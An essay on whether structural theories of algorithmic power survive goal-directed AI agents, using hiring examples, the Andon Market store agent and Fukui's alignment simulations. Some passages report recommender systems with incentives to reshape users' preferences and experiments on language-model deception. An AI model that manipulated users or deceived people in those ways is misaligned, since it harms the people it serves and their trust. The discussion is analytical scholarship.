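# Whether structural theories of algorithmic power survive the shift to goal-directed AI agents

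## Structural theories of algorithmic power and the systems they described

Structural theories of algorithmic power explain software's effects on people through rules, routines and incentives, and can do so without identifying anyone who intended those effects. Scholars developed these theories by studying systems that classify and rank people. It is an open question how much of them still applies to AI systems that plan, act and pursue goals.

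In this literature, "algorithm" usually means software that sorts people or content, for example by scoring borrowers, ranking social media posts or flagging travellers for a second search. A structural theory of power explains the effects of this sorting through social arrangements (rules, roles, incentives, categories) and does not require that any actor intended them. An agent-centred account explains an outcome through the goals and choices of an identifiable actor, human or artificial.

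### Power to act and power over others

The word "power" has two senses that are easy to confuse. "Power to" is the capacity to act and bring about results, while "power over" is a relation in which one party has a hold on another. In *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, the sociologist Massimo Airoldi (2023) uses this distinction to ask separately whether machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from examples, have agency and how they dominate people. A system with little power to act can still have power over people. A credit-scoring model, for example, only outputs a number, but that number may determine whether a family gets a mortgage.

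Airoldi identifies two views of algorithmic agency. In what he calls the networked view, an algorithm has no agency apart from the people and equipment around it. The model case comes from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who describes hotel managers attaching metal weights to room keys. The weights help to get the keys back, but only within a hotel whose managers want them back. The anthropologist Nick Seaver similarly describes software as networked systems with "hundreds of hands reaching into them". The cultural view holds that learning systems have some independence, because they adapt to data and produce outputs that no developer specified. Its supporters often cite financial trading, where programs deal with one another unsupervised. Airoldi thinks the two views complement each other, but he sees a drawback in the cultural one. If developers and managers can disclaim control over their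 artificial agents, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the outcome.

The sharper division concerns power over. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave the classic agent-centred definition: A has power over B so far as A can bring B to act in a way that B otherwise would not. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts the traffic does. Dahl measures the amount of power by a subtraction:

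M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

His example is a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so the professor's power over whether he reads the book is 0.98.

Dahl restricts the actors to people and human aggregates such as groups, offices and governments, but his measure does not depend on what A intends. If a father's request to mow the lawn always makes his son go swimming instead, the father has, in Dahl's terms, negative power over the boy. Only the restriction to human actors, not the measure itself, prevents software from being A. The definition does require an identifiable A whose act comes before B's response and makes a difference to it, a requirement that structural theorists drop.

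### Foucault, Rouvroy and Berns, and Young

Governmentality is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's (1926–1984) term for governing people by shaping the conditions in which they act. For example, a city can reduce traffic in its centre without banning cars by narrowing the roads, raising the price of parking and running more buses. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, a study of platform users, traces the idea to a lecture of February 1978 and to Foucault's later remark that to exercise power is to structure "the possible field of action of others". Governing this way requires knowledge of the governed, so it relies on institutions, statistics and procedures. McKelvey and Roberge, in *Recursive Power*, stress that it is mundane, operating in the classroom and the asylum and targeting a whole population. It also works by dividing people into categories.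 Foucault (1982), in *The Subject and Power*, gives the examples of the mad and the sane, the sick and the healthy, and criminals and "good boys". He adds that this kind of power acts only on free subjects, because someone with no options has no conduct to steer.

In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) argue that big data takes statistics away from its old reference point, the average man. They use "algorithmic governmentality" to mean steering behaviour through the automated collection and analysis of data, without addressing people as reasoning subjects. They describe three stages, which in practice blur together. Firms and governments first store traces of purchases, trips and words by default, before anyone knows what use the traces will have. Software then searches the stored data for correlations, with no hypothesis to test. Finally,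 operators match individuals to profiles built from those correlations and act on what each person will probably do, often by changing the person's surroundings rather than giving orders. In their account, power reaches people through a profile (potential fraudster, promising student) and bypasses what they understand or want. Mistakes do not discredit such a system, because each one becomes new data. Operators screening for fraud or terrorism do not even count false alarms as mistakes, since they aim to miss no real case. Rouvroy and Berns note, however, that even increasingly autonomous machines depend on their initial design and reflect their designers' expectations.

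These two accounts are in tension because Foucault's idea of governing requires a subject who acts and could act otherwise, while Rouvroy and Berns describe a technique that bypasses the reflecting subject altogether. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* adopts much of Rouvroy and Berns's analysis but concludes, closer to Foucault, that platform users have a limited "pseudo" agency and still keep some room to question, refuse and resist. McKelvey and Roberge also disagree with Rouvroy and Berns on some points, and warn against reading governmentality as strategy and technique alone. They argue that beliefs about where AI is taking humanity also steer money and policy, and their main example is Elon Musk's talk of AI as a demon that its makers summon.

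In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2006) defines structural injustice as harm to a group of people that results from many others pursuing their own aims, mostly within accepted rules. Her cases include homelessness and the exploitation of workers in global supply chains. A tenant may become homeless even though neither the landlord who charged the going rent nor the buyer who outbid the tenant wronged anyone in particular. In *Responsibility for justice*, Young describes such people as implicated but not to blame. She calls the usual way of assigning responsibility, which is to find a culprit, the liability model. Her own social connection model does not isolate perpetrators. It evaluates the background conditions of action, is concerned more with the future than the past, treats responsibility as shared, and holds that people can discharge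 it only by acting together. Many everyday acts fall within its scope, and Godoy remarks in *Reconceiving responsibility* that even shopping for light bulbs now raises questions of responsibility. Young did not develop this theory for software, but it fits software well because so many people contribute to what a scoring system does.

### Airoldi's four dimensions of algorithmic domination

Later writers added many labels, including "algocracy", "hypernudging" and "soft biopower". In *Teorie e dimensioni del potere algoritmico, tra agency e dominio*, Airoldi (2024) complains that "algorithmic power" had become a buzzword, which writers tied to theory with a quick citation, usually of Foucault. He summarizes the field in four dimensions.

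Opaque coercion is force that works whether or not the person subjected to it knows of it or accepts it. For example, a bank's software computes a score and discards a loan application. Airoldi likens this more to an earthquake than to a court ruling. Following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, he attributes the opacity to corporate secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and models that combine so many variables that even experts cannot reconstruct the reasoning. Computational authority depends on belief. A surgeon operates as the diagnostic software suggests because she trusts it, and she may lose that trust if such software makes an obvious mistake. Airoldi places the two at opposite ends of a scale of how aware people are of the power acting on them.

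Structural conditioning concerns society as a whole. Models learn past inequality from their training data and reproduce it in their predictions, as when a crime-prediction model is trained on biased police reports and amplifies their bias. Data governmentality concerns the kinds of people a system produces. Airoldi's example is Lucas Introna's study of the plagiarism detector Turnitin, in which students and academics internalize the program's logic and come to govern themselves as the "original writer" it presupposes.

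Only structural conditioning and data governmentality are strictly structural. One could restate the bank's refusal or the surgeon's deference in Dahl's terms, with the lender or the hospital as A. Airoldi's map therefore covers more than the structural theories do, and some of what it covers was always open to an agent-centred reading.

### A credit score and a feed

Suppose a lender gains 10 on every 100 it lends when the borrower repays, and loses 50 when the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, a loan is profitable on average when 10(1 − p) is greater than 50p, or when p is below one in six. The lender trains a model on its past loans to estimate p for each new applicant, and refuses everyone whose estimate is above one in six. If work in one district has long been badly paid and insecure, its residents will have defaulted more often. The model uses the district, or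 something correlated with living there, to predict default. The lender therefore refuses a careful borrower along with her neighbours, even if no loan officer is prejudiced against them. Because she never gets the loan, she never produces the repayment record that might have corrected the estimate.

The investigator would find that many people contributed. A credit bureau supplied the records, an analyst chose the variables, a manager set the cut-off, and investors expected a return. Earlier borrowers, who had no say, provided the examples. Each of them could defend their own part, which is the situation Young's model is designed to explain. The applicant plays a part too. If she learns that a short credit history counts against her, she may take out a card she does not need and pay it off each month to look like a good risk. Foucault's account explains this better than Rouvroy and Berns's,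 because she has thought about her category and is trying to change it.

A feed-ranking system estimates how likely a given user is to click, watch or reply to each post it could show, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. The user's responses then become data for later rankings, so someone who watches videos of kittens will see more of them and watch more. Airoldi cites a 2015 estimate that automated recommendations generate about 80% of the hours people stream on Netflix. No one orders or threatens the viewer, but people who post live under a constant "threat of invisibility", according to studies of Facebook users and Instagram influencers by Taina Bucher and Kelley Cotter that Airoldi cites. Those who try to escape it have to adapt to a ranking rule they can mostly only guess at.

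Users have to work to find out how platforms sort them. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* describes 47 master's students who each used European data protection law to request their own data from one of eight platforms, and kept diaries of what they received. Of the students, 77% had never made such a request. They were taking a course on data and digital technology, so other users probably know less about how platforms sort them.

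In both cases, the structural theories are weakest in explaining the objective. Someone at the lender chose profit per loan as the target, and someone at the platform chose clicks and viewing time. If the platform's managers changed that target, the feeds of millions of people would change, and Dahl's subtraction would give a positive number with the managers as A. A structural theorist can reply that managers who stopped targeting viewing time would lose users to a rival, so their position explains their choice. That reply is sometimes true and sometimes an excuse, and judging it requires evidence about the particular market.

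### Three commitments

The structural accounts differ, but a full-strength version of the position makes three claims:

1. Power needs no holder. An arrangement can steer people or shut them out although no one in it possesses the power to do so.
2. Power works through people's ordinary conduct. Borrowing, scrolling, posting and hiring are the means by which it takes effect.
3. Position in an arrangement explains power. To know why an outcome occurred, one looks at who stands where, with what incentives and under what rules, before looking at anyone's aims.

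Each claim could fail. The first is doubtful where the rest of the arrangement would not have produced the same outcome without one identifiable actor or system. The second would be weaker if a system brought about results by its own actions, so that what people did hardly mattered. The third would be weaker if two systems with the same permissions and incentives behaved differently because they pursued different goals.

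Classifiers rarely put the claims to such a test, because a score does nothing until a bank acts on it. Airoldi wrote that developers decide a model's goal while the finished model emerges from data. His later article still held that AI systems, however sophisticated, in practice replicate patterns from their training data. The philosopher Seth Lazar treats algorithmic power as a matter of both structure and agency.

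### Terms for systems that act

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A system is goal-directed to the degree that an outcome it steers towards is the best predictor of its behaviour; the term implies nothing about consciousness. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend.

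Power-seeking means acquiring resources, options or influence because they help with a further goal, so the term describes why a system acts. Disempowerment is people's loss, from any cause, of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes that matter to them. A misaligned agent might cause it, and so might an owner with an obedient one. The gradual disempowerment thesis, from Jan Kulveit and co-authors, holds that it could also happen step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated power-seeking by AI.

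## What changes when a system plans and acts

The difference between ranking people and acting on a goal is clearest when two systems do the same job. Suppose a firm needs twelve maintenance technicians. One year it uses a model to rank the applicants, and the next year it gives all of its recruitment to an AI agent.

### One firm, two ways of hiring

In the first year, a personnel officer writes the advertisement and 600 people apply. The firm has trained a model on the records of its past technicians to estimate how likely an applicant is to stay for at least a year. The model sorts the 600 applicants by that estimate. A recruiter reads the top 60 files, interviews 25 people and makes 12 offers at a fixed salary. An applicant in 400th place has little chance, but she knows that she applied and the firm turned her down. She can complain to the recruiter, who can look up her score and read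 her file.

In the second year, the firm gives an agent access to job boards, email and a calendar, and the authority to make offers. The firm tells it to fill twelve posts by the end of June with people likely to stay a year, at an average salary of no more than £38,000. The agent writes three versions of the advertisement, runs each for two days and keeps the one that draws the most qualified replies. That version mentions early shifts and changing rotas, so parents who need regular hours do not apply. The agent then searches professional networking sites and writes to 300 people who had not applied. It starts negotiations with a low offer and raises it only for candidates who have another offer. By mid-May it has filled seven posts. It finds from its records that candidates from one town tend to drop out after the interview, so it stops writing to people there and looks elsewhere.

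| Step | Who decides | What the firm specified | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (first year) | The recruiter, using the model's order | The target: staying a year | A rejected applicant, to the recruiter |
| Advertisement | The agent | Nothing about the wording | Personnel staff, if they read it |
| Search | The agent | Nothing about where to look | Hardly anyone outside the firm, since people the agent passes over never hear of the job |
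| Negotiation | The agent and the candidate | The average salary | The candidate, who can refuse but cannot see what others got |
| Revised plan | The agent | The deadline | A manager who reads the agent's log |

The firm's managers chose the goal and the permissions and could veto any of these steps, but they no longer make the choices in between. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks of agents at work, describes cases in which so many parties share responsibility that workers can neither understand nor contest a decision. It recommends that employers set up channels for challenging what an agent decides. In this example, such a channel would help a candidate who dislikes her offer, but not the people in the town that the agent dropped, because they have no decision to challenge.

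### Four features of agentic systems

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four features that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Each is a matter of degree. Underspecification means the system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without being told how. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness means it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning means it makes decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

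The two hiring systems differ least in goal-directedness. The ranking model already scores high by this definition because training fitted it to one measurable target, although it takes no steps to reach that target. The systems differ more in directness, because the agent's emails and offers reach people without passing through a recruiter, and in underspecification, because the firm gave the agent a goal without specifying how to achieve it.

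Long-term planning has the least obvious effect. The salary budget for twelve posts at an average of £38,000 is £456,000. If the agent has to pay £41,000 to each of six candidates with rival offers, it has £210,000 left for the other six, or £35,000 each. Those six earn £6,000 less for the same work, partly because of what the agent agreed with other people, so their own files do not fully explain the gap. The ranking model, by contrast, computed each applicant's score from her own file.

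Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and distinguish it from autonomy. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it acts only inside the factory and only on the product it makes, so they call it autonomous but not agentic. They use the word "agentic" to counter a view they find in earlier scholarship, that developers fully control how their systems behave. They also insist that using the word does not shift moral responsibility from people to software, and they compare this to an employer's liability for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. On that view, the firm's managers are responsible for the advertisement that put parents off, even though none of them wrote it.

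### A shop with an agent as its manager

An experiment in San Francisco resembles the second year of the example. In April 2026 a startup called Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, and gave an agent named Luna a budget of $100,000 and a payment card. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and its mission was to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff on Indeed, held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes with the camera off, and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When a café that Andon Labs also runs needed a barista, the café's lead agent autonomously screened the CVs, interviewed by phone and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports.

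In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who was late to 17 of 23 shifts. The company is the main source for the story and gains from the publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. The case is still useful because the published conversation logs partly show who did what.

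### Five assumptions that fit a ranking system

Agents weaken, to different degrees, five assumptions that are reasonable when studying ranking systems: a person acts on the output, the deployer fixes the objective, harm is the sum of many separate decisions, the system changes only when someone redesigns it, and it governs only people.

A score has no effect until a recruiter acts on it, which fits the structural claim that power works through people's ordinary conduct. The recruiting agent removes the recruiter's conduct from this process, but it still depends on candidates to answer the advertisement and accept the salary. People also kept a reduced role at Andon Market, where staff are formally employees of Andon Labs. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that humans at the lab reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker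 and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the lab would intervene against an illegal or unethical decision but saw no need to here because the firing was warranted. If reviewers step in only on those grounds, the agent makes every ordinary management choice.

The deployer's control over the objective also becomes looser. Luna's task was to make a profit, which left the rules for staff open. When Andon Labs asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules, Luna wrote a handbook, as Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* recounts. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, and repeated lateness after that could mean fewer hours or dismissal. Luna thus wrote the rule under which it later recommended that someone lose their job, and it did so within its instructions. (Agents that act outside their instructions raise a separate problem.)

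This bears on the claim that position in an arrangement explains power. If another agent with the same shop, budget and permissions had written a stricter rule, position alone could not explain who was dismissed. According to News Anyway, Andon Labs tried roughly this comparison when it replayed the dismissal scenario with seven frontier models. Agreement among the models would support the structural explanation and disagreement would weaken it, but one scenario from one shop is weak evidence either way. A structural theorist could also point out that Luna's handbook resembles thousands of others. If Luna reproduced common employment practice, the rule came from that practice and Luna added little.

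People who see harm as a sum of separate decisions often check a ranking system by comparing how often it selects people from different groups. That check would miss the £6,000 gap among the technicians, since the firm hired all twelve. Chan and colleagues argue that examining a single decision is probably not enough to understand the reasons for a series of long-term decisions, so an investigator would need the agent's overall plan. This case challenges the claim that power needs no holder, because one system put the whole pattern together, rather than the many contributors in Young's account.

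The challenge to structural theories is weaker at the level of a whole labour market. If a thousand firms recruit through agents, no single plan covers them all, and the result is again the sum of separate choices. Earlier systems did not always fit the assumption that outcomes arise this way. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States.

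A ranking model stays the same until someone retrains it. The recruiting agent dropped a town from its search in mid-May with no change to its software, permissions or instructions, so its position is again a poor predictor of what it did. Luna's behaviour also changed, but less independently. Mint reports that it excused each late arrival at first and issued no warning, whereas The Free Press Journal describes months of repeated warnings and extra training. Both say it had lost track of its own policy. Luna proposed a verbal warning after the lab told it to search its memory for the handbook, then recommended dismissal after the lab added that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

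Much of Luna's behaviour therefore came from the lab's prompts, and some may have come from changes of model. The Star names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model in April, News Anyway names Claude Fable 5 for an incident in July, and Mint names Claude Opus 4.8 in its report of the firing. Anyone who sees only the behaviour cannot tell whether a change in it came from a revised plan, a lost file or a different model.

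Finally, agents are themselves subject to rules, whereas a ranking model seems only to govern applicants. At Andon Market, a separate system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt, the standing instructions it runs under, and alerts staff to breaches. According to *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025), infrastructure owners, such as cloud providers, financial institutions and software platforms, can use access policies and data-sharing rules to determine what other people's agents are able to do. If a job board limits automated messages, for example, the firm's agent will recruit differently.

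Candidates can use software as well. The Markup (2026) received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising a post, and some applicants had the same phone numbers or email addresses as each other. A recruiting agent would have to handle fabricated applications, though they do not prove that candidates used agents. Sharp and colleagues also cite negotiation studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently exploited a less capable consumer agent. A candidate whose agent is weaker than the firm's might lose salary in the same way, even though no person on either side bargained. That weakens the claim that power works through people's ordinary conduct, because power can also work through the conduct of software. The claim about position becomes stronger, because whoever owns the job board or the payment system can steer everyone's agents at once.

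### Recommender systems had already moved some of the way

At least one of the five assumptions had failed before agents arrived. Chan and colleagues note that by 2023 Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward.

Suppose a viewer watches 10 minutes a day, or 300 minutes over 30 days, when a platform shows him videos of a kind he already likes. If the platform instead shows him an unfamiliar kind, he watches only 4 minutes a day for the first five days, but then acquires a taste for it and watches 16 minutes a day for the remaining 25, for a total of 20 + 400 = 420 minutes. A system that evaluates each day's recommendations separately will keep showing the familiar videos, because 10 is more than 4. A system rewarded for the month's total gets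 more viewing time by changing what the viewer likes, even if no engineer asked for that.

According to Chan and colleagues, three studies have shown that recommender systems with long time horizons have incentives to change users' preferences, beliefs and psychology (Krueger and co-authors, 2020; Carroll and co-authors, 2022; Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2022). Krueger and co-authors also found that even a simple predictive system may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how its developers train it. The existence of an incentive does not prove that any live system acts on it, and Chan and colleagues consider measuring such behavior in real products an open problem.

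A recommender of this kind already reaches users without a person in between. Its decisions depend on one another, and it adapts to users' responses. But it can only choose which items to show, while the recruiting agent can write to strangers, bargain with them and commit the firm's money. The two therefore differ in degree, as Chan and colleagues' treatment of agency implies. Structural theories faced a problem before agents arrived, because anyone who regards a feed as purely structural has to account for a system that pursues viewing time over weeks. Those who think agents refute these theories also have to explain why feeds had not already done so.

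### How far deployed agents have moved

Most agents in use have far less freedom than the recruiting agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents running on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping.

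The longest stretches are growing, however, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions that share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that coding agents were active in over twice as large a proportion of projects on GitHub as they had been in late 2025.

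These figures come from one company, whose own model rated risk and human involvement, and the tool-call data end in early 2026. The more important weakness for the structural question is that the tool-call figures describe single actions. Anthropic could not reconstruct how those actions fitted together in its customers' systems, so the 0.8% leaves out any combined effect of a long series of reversible steps. The recruiting agent's decision to stop searching one town would count as a reversible step, if it was recorded at all.

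A person's involvement is also weak evidence that they are in control. La Malfa and colleagues used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, and 45 workers rated a sample from their own occupations 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. In the largest category, with 30.6% of the scenarios, an agent misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly. Of these, 69.5% arise where the agent assists a worker instead of replacing one, typically because the worker acts on the agent's confident but mistaken recommendation. In another 21.3% of the scenarios, workers lose their skills or stop checking what the agent produces, and 97% of those arise where the agent only assists.

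The 69.5% is more informative than the 97%, which is nearly true by definition because a worker who no longer does a task has no practice in it left to lose. Discriminatory outcomes, the category nearest to hiring, follow the opposite pattern, with 74% arising where the agent works alone. All these percentages describe scenarios that a language model wrote, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often such outcomes occur in real workplaces.

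The firm could bring back a recruiter to approve each of the agent's offers, so that a person would again act on the output. How much she decided would depend on how often she read the file and rejected the offer, which the firm could count. If she approved nearly everything out of habit, her approvals would be a clear example of power working through ordinary conduct.

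## The case that structural theories still hold

A defender of structural theories can accept the facts of both hiring examples and still deny that the recruiting agent holds power. The agent chose the wording, the search and the offers, but on this view that no more makes it a holder of power than setting a going wage makes the labour market one. Defenders reach this conclusion through three independent arguments. Some argue that agency is a status people confer, so no machine has it by itself. Others class large models with markets and bureaucracies, which also produce outcomes that no single person chose. Still others apply governmentality to the agents and treat them as governed.

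### Agency as a status that people confer

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to dispute how AI researchers use the word "agency". They criticize Chan and colleagues for treating agency as something a system can have more or less of. In their view, agency is not a quantity, and people have become more willing to treat software as an agent. They follow the sociologist Fabian Anicker and co-authors, who ask under what conditions people start treating an AI system as an agent and call this process "social licensing". California, for example, has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to act within set limits.

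Timaite and Castelle divide agency into two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability depends on how other people treat the agent: whether they praise or blame it, recognize its right to act or hold it to a duty. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from the mid-1990s with this scheme. All six included control and design, but only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any kind of accountability.

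They make a similar complaint about experiments on deception by language models. If a researcher prompts a model to pursue a goal that requires deceit and then finds deceit, the researcher has already assumed that the model has a duty to follow instructions and can foresee its reader's reaction. The model therefore counts as an agent for that researcher, though perhaps for nobody else. This criticism is fair when researchers prompt the behaviour they report, but weaker when a system deceives someone without such a prompt.

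The argument matters in practice because when a firm describes its software as autonomous, people may blame the software instead of the firm. Timaite and Castelle think this suits firms, and warn that legal personhood for AI agents would permit "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability for what its product did. Headlines about Andon Market attributed a firing to an AI boss, although the lab's staff had prompted, reviewed and carried it out. If people in the town that the recruiting agent dropped were told "the agent decided", they still wouldn't know who could put things right.

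Firms have an incentive to deflect blame, but there is less evidence that deflection works. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite research suggesting that people look for a human to hold accountable when a robot causes harm. A firm can also exaggerate its product's independence whether or not the product has any, so the worry about blame does not depend on their theory of agency.

They predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", partly because it would sound absurd to blame an agent or exchange gifts with one. Use of agents has grown considerably since, according to Anthropic's figures, but their test was about accountability, not uptake, and it is still hard to imagine anyone exchanging gifts with Luna. The more serious limitation is that a theory of who should answer for an outcome does not explain why the agent dropped that town and not another.

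### Models as markets and bureaucracies

*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The essay defines a social technology as a systematic means of reorganizing relationships among people. It cites the political scientist Henry Farrell's *AI as Governance* (2025) for the point that markets, bureaucracies and even democracy are social technologies. On this account, a language model connects its user with the many people whose writing it learned from, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine.

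Social technologies work by "coarse-graining", the essay's term for representing a complex situation by some of its features and discarding the rest. Prices and census categories are examples. These simplifications create winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain was sold in a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade requires a quality score of 80. A farmer whose grain scores 78 gets the lower price. The elevator owner who buys it mixes it with an equal load scoring 82 and sells the whole lot as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the rules looked technical. Elevator owners profited from their place in the system, as the structural claim about position would predict.

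If AI agents are also social technologies, planning extends their reach without making them a new kind of actor. The recruiting agent would then be a small, fast personnel department. A ministry already has all four features that Chan and colleagues list: its mandate leaves the means open, its decisions affect people directly, it pursues targets, and it plans years ahead. People have long talked about ministries and markets as if they had minds, but social scientists have learned to explain them without taking that talk literally.

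The essay applies this approach to Chinese officials who judge provincial administrators by statistics such as GDP, which the administrators then manipulate. If senior officials come to rely on reports from language models, their subordinates will try to influence the documents the models process. The two groups would be competing over the model, which is not itself a participant, and either could gain depending on the technology and who controls its inputs.

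Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, makes a related case. He describes agents as a flock of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 paper's term for language models as systems that reproduce likely patterns from their training data. He accepts that agents have improved and that people find them useful, and he wants critics to stop relying on the claim that AI does not work. He worries that errors accumulate unseen over many steps, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. As an example, he imagines a town whose rubbish-collection software sends requests to a file that the software deletes every night.

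The Knight essay also makes the technical claim that language models are not optimizers. An optimizer adjusts the model during training, but the finished model does not search for the best value of anything, and its reasoning tends to become less coherent as it goes on. This counts against stories in which a machine pursues one goal relentlessly, but it does not show that agents lack goals. The recruiting agent only has to keep revising its plan until it has filled the twelve technician posts, even if it does not find the best technicians in the country. Human organizations also settle for "good enough", and they still have aims. The essay argues mainly against the description "self-motivated", which is much stronger than "goal-directed".

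The comparison with a ministry also raises a problem for the claim that power works through people's ordinary conduct. Ministries act through officials who can delay an order or adapt it to local circumstances. According to the Knight Institute essay, a clerk who meets an unusual case can use it to refine her understanding of a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned. If agents replace the clerks, power works through the conduct of fewer people. The claims that power needs no holder and that position explains power survive this change better.

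### Alignment training as pastoral power

Most applications of Foucault to AI treat people as the governed party. *Digital Governmentality* (Lagdameo, 2025) describes ChatGPT and similar systems as an apparatus that shapes users' conduct while appearing neutral, and *Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024) argues that the real target of alignment is the end user. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) instead treats the model as the governed party.

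Fukui uses "alignment" to mean the techniques that make a model's outputs conform to values its designers chose, including training on human feedback and safety instructions in the system prompt. Pastoral power is Foucault's term for governing through care, as a priest does when he takes responsibility for each member of his flock and expects to know their inner life. Fukui singles out two of its practices, exhaustive confession and an obedience that has become part of one's character. He finds both in constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The self-criticism corresponds to confession, and the resulting disposition to be helpful and harmless corresponds to obedience.

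"Iatrogenesis" means harm that a treatment causes. Fukui treats sex offenders, some of whom learn to describe their distorted thinking fluently without changing how they behave. He argues that alignment has a similar effect on language models.

### Fukui's simulations

Fukui tested this idea with 262 simulations. In each, four language-model agents share a closed facility for seven simulated days and discuss increasingly uncomfortable topics, ending with a vote on whether to expel someone. On each turn an agent speaks publicly, whispers to one other agent, or writes a monologue that the others cannot see. Fukui combines counts of monologues and keywords into two indices:

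Collective pathology = z(monologue) + z(sexual words) − z(protective words)

Dissociation = z(monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Here z is how many standard deviations a count is above or below the average. A run that is one standard deviation above average on monologues and protective words, and one below on sexual words, scores 3 for dissociation and −1 for collective pathology.

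Fukui varied censorship across 141 runs, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 in English and Japanese. In some runs, software blocked one agent's sexual remarks, either openly or without telling anyone. Other runs had no censorship or had an agent that was instructed to keep quiet. Fukui predicted that hidden censorship would disturb a group more, because pastoral power works by not looking like power. Collective pathology was higher under hidden than open censorship in seven of the eight combinations of model and language (p = 0.035, one-sided). But when he compared hidden censorship with no censorship, only one of the eight differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and GPT-4o and Grok-2 showed the opposite pattern in Japanese.

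The other 121 runs used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with three levels of instruction. The lightest had no system prompt, the middle level had Meta's standard safety prompt, and the heaviest added six principles and a requirement to check every output against them. Dissociation was higher at the heaviest level than at the lightest in all four combinations of language and censorship. In English without censorship, for example, it rose from −2.41 to 1.35. Under the heaviest instructions, hidden censorship made no detectable difference. Fukui takes this to confirm that the agents had become their own supervisors, but about ten runs per condition are too few to rule out a difference.

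A result supports the Foucauldian reading only if pastoral power predicts it and a simpler explanation does not. The simpler explanation here is that models follow instructions. A later study, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), lists the six principles in its heavy prompt, which include human dignity and a ban on sexually explicit content. If the earlier prompt was similar, a model that followed it would use fewer sexual words and probably more protective ones. Both changes raise the dissociation score by definition.

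Fukui acknowledges that he constructed the dissociation index after seeing the pattern it measures, and that he varied prompts rather than training. The second limitation is serious because the pastoral argument concerns values that a model cannot distinguish from its own dispositions, and a paragraph of instructions at the top of a prompt is a poor substitute for those.

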